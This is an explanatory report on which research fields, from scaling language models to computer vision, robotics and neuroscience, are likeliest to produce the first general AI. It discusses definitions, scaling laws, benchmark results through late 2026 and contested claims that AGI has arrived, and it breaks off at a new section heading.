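# Which research fields are most likely to produce the first general AI

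## What it means for a field to produce general AI

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a capable human. Some people claim it already exists, but most researchers think it is still in the future, and they disagree about which field it will come from. In 2026, most of the money and people in AI go into language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Other researchers expect the decisive work to come from computer vision and robotics, from sciences that use AI (to predict protein structures, for instance), or from the study of the brain.

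Goertzel (2023) recounts in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that the founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to build human-like general intelligence. Until very recently, though, every system in practical use was "narrow". A chess program, for example, could beat the world champion but do nothing else. The term "Artificial General Intelligence" came later. Goertzel made it the title of a 2005 book, then found out that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. He concedes that it has no agreed definition but doesn't mind, since biologists get along without a crisp definition of life. That seems right for doing research, but a forecast about which field will produce general AI first needs a criterion for when a field has done so.

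### The basic methods

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, which passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training usually starts from random weights. A program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers, usually on a lot of data.

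The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word in a text, the network computes how relevant the other words are and mixes in information from the relevant ones, so in "the river burst its banks" the word "banks" can draw on "river". Andrej Karpathy, an early member of the AI company OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*, that a transformer will learn patterns from audio or video just as well as from text.

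A language model is a neural network, now nearly always a transformer, that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pre-training. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that earn higher rewards. A standard example is a program that learns to play an Atari game from only the screen and the score.

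Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a transformer, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Patel gives figures for Llama 3, an older model from Meta: 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Scaling means raising N, D and C while the method stays largely the same. The companies that train the most capable models of their time are the frontier laboratories.

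### Three finish lines

This report counts a system as general AI if an employer can give it a job that a person could do from home with a computer, and it does the job. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a test of this kind, in which the system is trained for a job such as call-centre operator, then does the work with ongoing feedback, and passes if it performs as well as a skilled human. OpenAI's charter has a related definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

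For office work, the frontier laboratories look closest. The work arrives as text, code and files, which their models already handle, and the Remote Labor Index measures progress directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the index, which consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional. When the index came out, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, in mid-2026, the figure was 16.1%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high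 scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

The word "most" in OpenAI's definition is also a problem. Karpathy told Patel that OpenAI's original idea covered any economically valuable task, and that leaving out physical work was the first concession people made. He guessed that pure knowledge work is 10% to 20% of the economy. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* counts tasks instead, and finds that a person could do about 34% of job tasks remotely, but that all five of the most important tasks can be done remotely in only about 13% of occupations. Neither number weights tasks by their value, so they can't settle whether software alone could meet the definition. Still, if about a third of work is remote, a system with no body can't do most work, and OpenAI's definition, read literally, requires a robot.

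Some researchers include physical ability in the definition. *Physical AI (2026)* defines "Physical AGI" by how far a machine can apply and extend its skills beyond the conditions its makers prepared it for. A robot faced with a container whose opening is narrower than usual may be able to plan a new grasp using what it already knows. When its knowledge and skills both fall short, it has to learn, and every demonstration or manual adjustment it needs counts against it. By this definition, the remaining problems are in robotics, and work such as drafting contracts is the easier part of general AI.

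Others deliberately leave the body out. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Researchers at Google DeepMind take a middle position in their "Levels of AGI" scheme. As *Defining AI Agents (2026)* summarises it, physical abilities make a system more general, but a system can be general without them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (2026)* objects that a definition which excludes locomotion should not be called general. No experiment will settle this disagreement. The opening definition is in line with Hendrycks and colleagues, because it defines general AI by cognitive work.

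Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, would use a different threshold, based on the ability to learn. He told Patel in November 2025 that "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. He would build a system like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with.

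If general AI must be able to learn on the job, the frontier laboratories lose some of their lead, and researchers who study learning itself, in reinforcement learning and neuroscience, become stronger candidates. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has a commercial interest in the alternative, so the fraction is worth little as a measurement, but it shows how much his definition changes which fields seem to be ahead. Some independent evidence supports the idea that learning is what current systems lack. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, at 57% of general AI on their scale, and *Artificial General Intelligence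 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), singles out long-term memory among the critical deficits.

However, the learning definition leaves open what counts as learning, a question that *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence (2026)* raises. Picking up a task from examples in a prompt might count, and so might a further round of training. If the definition is read generously, a model with broad enough pre-training can meet it while only appearing to learn, which would again make the frontier laboratories the leading candidates.

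People seldom choose one of these definitions before they choose a research programme. *Pathways to AGI (2026)* attributes disagreements over definitions to differences in the type of intelligence people want and how they expect to achieve it. A roboticist whose definition requires a body has, to some extent, already decided which field will produce general AI first. Forecasts can also depend heavily on the definition. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two definitions were 69 years apart.

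### Idea, material, system

Even when people agree on what counts as general AI, more than one field can correctly be said to have produced it, because "produce" covers three jobs: finding the key idea, supplying either the data the idea needs to work or the test that shows it working, and building the system.

In a hypothetical case, a neuroscience group studying sleeping mice discovers a rule that determines which connections the brain protects when it stores a new memory. The group publishes the rule, but few people outside neuroscience read the paper. Meanwhile, a consortium of robotics laboratories has spent five years recording warehouse robots as they encounter unfamiliar tasks, and has turned the recordings into a public test of how quickly a machine learns a new job. An engineer at a frontier laboratory reads the mouse paper, tries the rule on a small model, and finds that it scores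 much higher on the robotics test. Her company then spends several billion dollars training its largest model with the rule. The trained model can learn bookkeeping in a week and doesn't forget it when it learns tax law.

Newspapers would credit the company. A historian of science might well credit the mouse group, and the roboticists could fairly object that nobody would have noticed the rule without their test. All three would be partly right. An investor who wanted to own the first general AI should have bought the company's shares, while a government that wanted several years' warning should have read neuroscience journals. So "general AI will come from neuroscience" and "general AI will come from a frontier laboratory" can both be true, and two people who argue over them may agree about what will happen.

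"First" also needs a definition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. Here, "first" refers to the earliest of these moments. For a while, perhaps only the builders of the first general AI would know about it.

### The mainstream moves

Mainstream AI research is whatever work draws most of the field's money and people at a given time. In 2026 that means scaling language models and training them further, though not long ago it meant something quite different.

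In the 2000s neural networks were one approach among many, alongside decision trees, statistical models and hand-written logic. Brian Tomasik, a writer on the long-term future, was studying machine learning in 2007. He recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that it looked to him like a computer scientist's version of statistics, and that neural networks looked like an elaborate form of a standard statistical technique. Karpathy came across deep learning because he happened to be near Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, and he described it to Patel as "a niche little subject on the side".

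In Karpathy's account, an image-recognition network called AlexNet brought nearly everyone over to neural networks in 2012, but each network still did a single task. Reinforcement learning on games became prominent from about 2013, and OpenAI put much of its effort there for some years, which Karpathy now calls a misstep. Language models then took over. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever describes an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. His company is a bet on that last period, so he has a stake in its arriving on time. The start of the scaling period is easier to check, and if anything 2020 is early, since Goertzel wrote in September 2023 that language models had come to dominate AI within the previous year.

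At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, and without rewards it has nothing to learn from. Computer-using agents exist today, but their builders start from a language model that can already interpret some of what is on the screen. Around 2016, a forecaster could have named the right goal and the right laboratory and still missed the need for a language model.

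The prediction that "mainstream AI" will produce general AI can hardly be wrong unless it specifies a date for "mainstream". If a rival method starts to work, it will attract money and people, and by the time it yields general AI it will be the mainstream. The prediction is worth debating if "mainstream" means the mainstream as of 2026. The question is then whether language models, scaled and further trained, will produce general AI without a key idea from elsewhere.

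### Where AI stops and other fields begin

Tomasik sees no "sharp distinction" between AI and other fields. AI software depends heavily on hardware, and at least a little on programming languages, operating systems and networks. AI also overlaps with neuroscience, and would overlap far more if someone copied a whole brain into software before anyone designed a general AI from scratch. Funding, education and commercial demand shape the field from outside. He also thinks it plausible that general AI will emerge from a lot of narrow work combined in the right way, in which case no single field would have produced it.

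Most of that text dates from 2014, and the point about hardware has become stronger as training runs have grown. Goertzel adds that it is also unclear which techniques count as AI: most people don't count linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), non-linear regression is a borderline case, and a simple neural network could pass for either AI or a fancy regression.

The question about fields still has some meaning. Although their knowledge may overlap, fields have separate journals, conferences, funders and job markets, and a result can be known in one for years before anybody in another hears of it. Tomasik's argument most weakens claims about who found the idea, since ideas have mixed ancestry. It weakens claims about who builds the system much less, because very few organisations can pay for the largest training runs and it is usually clear which ones they are.

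### Karpathy's candidates

In 2017 Karpathy gave a talk on where general AI could come from. His list is a convenient map of the options as they looked just before language models took over:

- Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that carry the right answer, such as photographs with captions. The hope was that more examples and bigger networks would be enough.
- Unsupervised learning, in which the system finds structure in raw data without labels, for instance by predicting a missing part from the rest.
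- AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every program that could be generating what it observes, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler explanations count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.
- Brain simulation, which would copy the workings of a real brain into software in enough detail that it thinks.
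- Artificial life, which would let simple creatures compete and evolve in a simulated world until intelligence appears, as it did on Earth.
- Something not on our radar.

Supervised and unsupervised learning have more or less merged, because developers now pre-train a system on unlabelled text and then train it on examples with good answers. AIXI is still more a definition of perfect behaviour than a plan for a machine. Tomasik calls even a version with limits on time and program length "astronomically expensive to compute". By 2025, Karpathy himself sounded unenthusiastic about the biological routes. He told Patel that he is hesitant to take inspiration from brains, because evolution made them and AI developers aren't running evolution. His practical substitute is pre-training on the internet, a "crappy evolution" that gives a system its built-in knowledge.

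The list is organized by method, so it leaves out robotics and protein science, although either could supply an idea, a body of data or a decisive test to people who use one of the listed methods. Neuroscience appears only as simulation, but many who look to the brain today want to use its learning principles rather than copy a particular brain. Nobody can estimate the last entry's chances from current research, more or less by definition. Neural networks in the 2000s would not have belonged in that entry, because they were already well known, even though few people expected them to succeed.

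## The case for the laboratories that scale language models

Before a large training run begins, researchers at the frontier laboratories can estimate roughly how well the new model will predict text. They do this with scaling laws, formulas they fit to the results of many smaller runs. In most other candidate fields, nobody can say what the next few years of work will bring.

### A formula for the next model

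Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, they took the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all the tokens, so a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. The formula they fitted is

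L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from a limited model, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

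Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens,

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, the larger run needs a hundred times the compute. It raises the model's typical probability for the correct next token (a geometric mean) from about 14% to about 16%, and by this formula no amount of scaling would raise it past about 18%. This small increase removes half of all the loss that scaling can remove. The remaining errors also tend to be in predictions that require a model to have followed the rest of the text, such as the last line of a proof or the culprit in a detective story.

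The formula also helped DeepMind build a better model. Earlier advice was to use a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

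Some of the published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then fitted the formula again. They found that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had distorted the data term by about 13%, and that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these, the worked example gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger run, so the hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12.

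The correction strengthened the main finding. The original fit implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, even though DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The new fit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the best ratio would stay constant as budgets grow if a and b were equal. They nearly are, so with the new constants, a hundred times the compute changes the ratio by only about a tenth.

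The form of the equation may still improve. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified law whose error far outside the fitted range was, in one test, about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model, so it may prefer a smaller one trained for longer. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

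### Why lower loss is not the same as ability

The formula has no term for any skill. The loss is an average over every token, including commas, football results and legal boilerplate, and a model can lower it by getting better at predicting any of these without getting better at planning a project. The formula also describes loss only on text like the model's training data, so it doesn't predict performance on a task that nobody has written about.

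The link between loss and any particular skill can also be quite irregular. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will get the whole calculation right about 11% of the time. If a bit more scaling raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the rate for the whole calculation rises to about 60%. Someone who marks only final answers would report a sudden new ability, although the underlying improvement was smooth. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities are artefacts of this sort of scoring.

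A forecaster can predict next year's loss fairly accurately without knowing whether next year's model can do an accountant's job. The Chinchilla result is some evidence that lower loss means greater ability, since the model with the lower predicted loss also did better on exams, but exams are much closer to the training text than most jobs are.

### What the laboratories added

Scaling also needs text, and the supply is limited. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will run out of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032. In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) found two ways around this limit: generating synthetic data and designing algorithms that get more out of existing data. Without either, they expected small models to dominate the market.

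The laboratories have since relied heavily on a form of reinforcement learning that produces its own training material. Developers set tasks with clear correct answers, such as programming exercises, and a program checks each attempt and rewards the ones that pass. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the method as a practice gym and credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

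Reinforcement learning works on these models because they are pre-trained first. Unlike Karpathy's web agent, a model trained on most of the internet can solve some of the tasks from the start, so it has rewards to learn from. After that, the amount of practice it can get depends on how many tasks developers can invent and check, and no longer on how much people have written.

Models have also gained two abilities that didn't require replacing the transformer. They now write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. They also use tools. For example, a model that can run code can use it to do long arithmetic and to check whether a program crashes before delivering it.

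*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on compute, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. These factors multiply to 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate, the hundredfold step in the worked example takes two years.

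Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains from algorithms largely to many small changes that add up, and much less to breakthroughs like the transformer. If they're right, this strongly favours the frontier laboratories, because large, well-funded engineering teams are good at finding small changes and can keep finding them without anyone having a brilliant idea. But every factor in the estimate is uncertain, and they accept that simple scaling laws sometimes break down. They also think progress under the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

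### The record to late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two quite different scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

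| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two harnesses were mixed in the widely shared comparison of 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large gain. OpenAI had already shown how much the set-up matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The same two changes allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to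 finish a six-level game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

The table also shows the effect of longer reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra's score more than triples between low and maximum effort, although for unclear reasons it scores higher with no reasoning than with a little. With better memory, the amount of reasoning hardly matters.

In April 2025, AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* relayed a RAND report's criticism that language models memorise instead of reasoning and falter when someone rephrases a simple problem. That criticism is hard to reconcile with Astra, a model that works out the rules of unfamiliar games and, while playing, invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and planned moves.

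Few mathematics tests are still hard enough to challenge the best language models. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, against 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures come from OpenAI, which makes Astra. The newer training methods are also best suited to work like mathematics with checkable answers, so success there is weaker evidence of ability in other work, such as managing a building site.

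METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long tasks take a skilled human, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025), though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the best-known trend in the field has no reliable recent points for the strongest models.

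### The claim that general AI has arrived

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of reaching AGI, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Both lead companies that gain from the claim.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the most striking evidence, wrote about Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, which real life mostly lacks. Not all the specialists whom the magazine Information Age consulted in Australia accepted OpenAI's claim either, as the title of *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) suggests. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser observes that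 the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has shifted.

In November the debate turned to superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, about where a certain function equals zero, is among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two days later Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. The result would be extraordinary if the proof is correct, but mathematicians need time to check it, and one theorem is a narrow test of generality.

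According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

Huang's and Brockman's claims look premature by the remote-job test in the opening section. The best score on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026 was 16.1%, far short of what a whole job would require. Astra came later and may well score higher, but it would have to score several times higher to pass the test.

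### Three objections and the replies

Even if general AI is not here yet, language models might still be the way to get it. People who doubt this mostly cite the models' frozen weights, need for large amounts of data, and unreliability on long tasks.

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends, and it starts every conversation with them unchanged, whereas an employee who makes a mistake on Monday is usually better at the job by Friday. Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, thinks fixed weights also stop language models from having truly new ideas. He told the publication Transformer that the models are like a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes. His company combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning. As evidence, it offered a butterfly-inspired design for a light, strong, flexible sheet.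 When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, although neither is an engineer.

Defenders of language models reply that a system can learn without changing its weights if it keeps good records. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to its coding tool Codex that lets Astra keep notes through a long job and search everything that happened earlier. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this, since better memory alone raised Astra's score from 62.7% to nearly 100%. As for new ideas, OpenAI credits Astra with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

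Notes have limits, though. A new accountant who had to look everything up in a perfect diary of her first year would be slow, and the diary would not give her a feel for which invoices are suspicious. ARC-AGI-3 games are short, and nobody has shown that a model can do one job for a year by relying on notes alone.

LeCun's comparison with learner drivers is a complaint about sample efficiency, or how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Transformer makes a similar comparison between its writer, who learned to drive in 50 supervised hours, and the self-driving company Waymo, which has recorded over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The scaling law shows that sample efficiency is also low for text. With the published constants, halving the loss that comes from limited data takes about 12 times as much data, and even with the corrected constants it takes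 nearly 7 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves urged researchers to find methods with better exponents.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's games, and about half as many on average. So at least in small, rule-bound worlds, a language model can now learn from very little experience. ARC Prize had expected this to remain a difference between humans and AI, predicting that models might solve its games but would need many more moves than people do.

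That answers only part of the objection, because the count of moves leaves out the trillions of tokens the model was trained on before the game. But the humans had also learned before the game. One of LeCun's critics replied that "the 17 year old had 17 years of training", and one could add a few hundred million years of evolution. If pre-training plays the part of evolution, as Karpathy suggests, then a company only has to do it once per model, and every copy benefits. Its inefficiency may not matter much for producing the first general AI. It matters more in work where nobody can collect the data, such as a surgeon's rare emergencies.

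The third objection seems the hardest to answer. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error only 37% of the time. In OpenAI's own results, Astra's scores drop sharply as the work becomes more like a job. It scored 97.6% on the hardest mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (a coding benchmark), 41.4% on AutomationBench (a test of professional work) and 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks. METR's horizons are also for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an employee. People who work on world models (learned models that predict how a situation will change) suspect that language models lack a proper grasp of cause and effect.

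The same arithmetic gives the laboratories some reason for hope, because a model that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks feasible, and a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will succeed more often than this calculation suggests. Progress has also been quick. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, less than half of Astra's score.

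Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that general AI should be a system of specialised agents that divide the work, rather than a single model, which has to compromise between tasks. They support this with a proof that halving a learner's error doubles the data needed for each independent dimension of the problem. A learner covering 20 dimensions therefore needs about a million times the data to halve its error, while a specialist covering 5 needs 32 times.

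The proof assumes that the system reliably sends each task to the right specialist, and that the single model exploits none of the structure in its data. Real language models exploit much of that structure, so the system's true advantage must be much smaller. Even if Liao and colleagues are right, the frontier laboratories would lose little. Two of their examples of early agent systems are Codex and Claude Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic built on their own language models.

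### Is scaling enough?

Language models drafted most of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which assesses language models, while human researchers directed and checked the work. Its account of the dispute is still useful because it separates two questions that people often confuse: whether scaling will keep producing gains, and whether those gains lead to general intelligence.

People who think scaling is enough point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and that today's models do competent work in coding, medicine, mathematics and much else, which no earlier AI system did. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at any particular size. Skeptics expect a plateau, or expect scores to keep rising while the models stay brittle in unfamiliar situations. Some also doubt that language models could even invent the method that replaces them. That last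 position is bold because it requires AI to be of little help with its own research.

Sutskever's "age of research" puts him only partly among the doubters, because he describes a return to research "just with big computers", and the frontier laboratories own most of the big computers. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gives a chance of roughly 50% that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, and a similar chance that existing techniques will lead to general AI with some further innovation. This is a fairly modest forecast from the head of a company that has bet on those techniques, and it leaves plenty of room for another field to supply an idea.

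The rapid scaling of language models leaves less room for another field to produce general AI first. Language models could get there first without being the best route, or even an efficient one, because most of the alternatives are at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Researchers in a rival field would have to get their approach working and then develop it, while effective compute for language models increases perhaps tenfold a year.

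Investment also supports the case for laboratories that scale language models, although it is weaker evidence than it looks. Big technology firms now spend over a hundred times as much on AI infrastructure in a year as the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received in a decade. But as Sarma and colleagues observe, the firms that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind.

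Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. The informative results would be on unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Loss and benchmark scores would settle little, because loss will probably keep falling and both camps expect scores to keep rising. Astra has done very well on unfamiliar problems when they are small games with fixed rules. If the next generation of models still can't finish most of an ordinary freelancer's projects, the case for a plateau will be much stronger than it is now.

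## The case for computer vision, robotics and learning from experience

Research on recognising photographs has already redirected mainstream AI once, which is a good precedent for computer vision producing what comes next if language models plateau. Some of the best-known critics of language models now work on vision, robotics or reinforcement learning. They disagree about methods, but they all think a general AI must learn by watching the world or acting in it, not mainly from what people have written.

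### How AlexNet won

In 2007 the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li began assembling ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants in its annual contest trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each program then made five guesses about each new photograph, and the judges counted an error if all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

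Their program, AlexNet, was a convolutional network. Its early layers slide the same small grids of weights across the whole picture, so the network has to learn to detect an edge only once. LeCun had used such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet was much larger, with five convolutional layers, three ordinary ones and about 60 million weights. Its makers trained it for five or six days on two video-game graphics cards. To keep it from memorising the photographs, they showed it shifted and mirrored copies, and randomly switched off half the units in two of the layers during training. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single one, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily.

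Other laboratories then built deeper networks and ran into a strange problem. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft found that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on its own training photographs. The extra layers could have done no harm by passing their input along unchanged, but training didn't find that solution. The Microsoft team therefore changed each block of layers so that its output was

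y = x + F(x)

where x is the input and F(x) is whatever the block has learned to add. A block with nothing to contribute now only has to learn F(x) = 0. With these residual connections, the team trained networks of up to 152 layers and cut the ImageNet error rate to 3.6%. Transformers use the same connections, so today's large language models depend on a solution that researchers found while classifying photographs.

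The AlexNet precedent is better evidence that the mainstream can change quickly than that vision will change it again. AlexNet's central idea came from neural-network researchers whom most vision specialists had ignored. The vision field supplied the photographs and a contest with an indisputable result. Speech recognition also switched to neural networks before vision did. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun recalls that practically every mobile speech recogniser was using a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech.

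### What text leaves out

LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong material, and in talks he has supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry perhaps two megabytes a second, so her eyes alone have given her

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10¹³ bytes at four bytes a token. Measured in bytes, a small child has already taken in more data than a large language model, and the child's data shows how objects fall, roll and break, which people seldom write down.

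Bytes are a poor measure of useful information, though, because successive moments of sight are nearly identical, while a page of text summarizes what somebody thought worth recording. People who are blind from birth receive far less sensory data than sighted people and are no less intelligent. The argument is stronger when it is about content rather than quantity. Text gives only the detail that one person needs to tell another, and a robot carrying a full cup needs more.

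LeCun also criticizes pure language models for lacking a world model that could predict the result of an imagined action. A machine with a world model could plan in a situation it had never encountered by simulating possible actions. Otherwise, he thinks, developers have to train the system for every situation it may encounter, and they will always miss some.

### Do language models lack world models?

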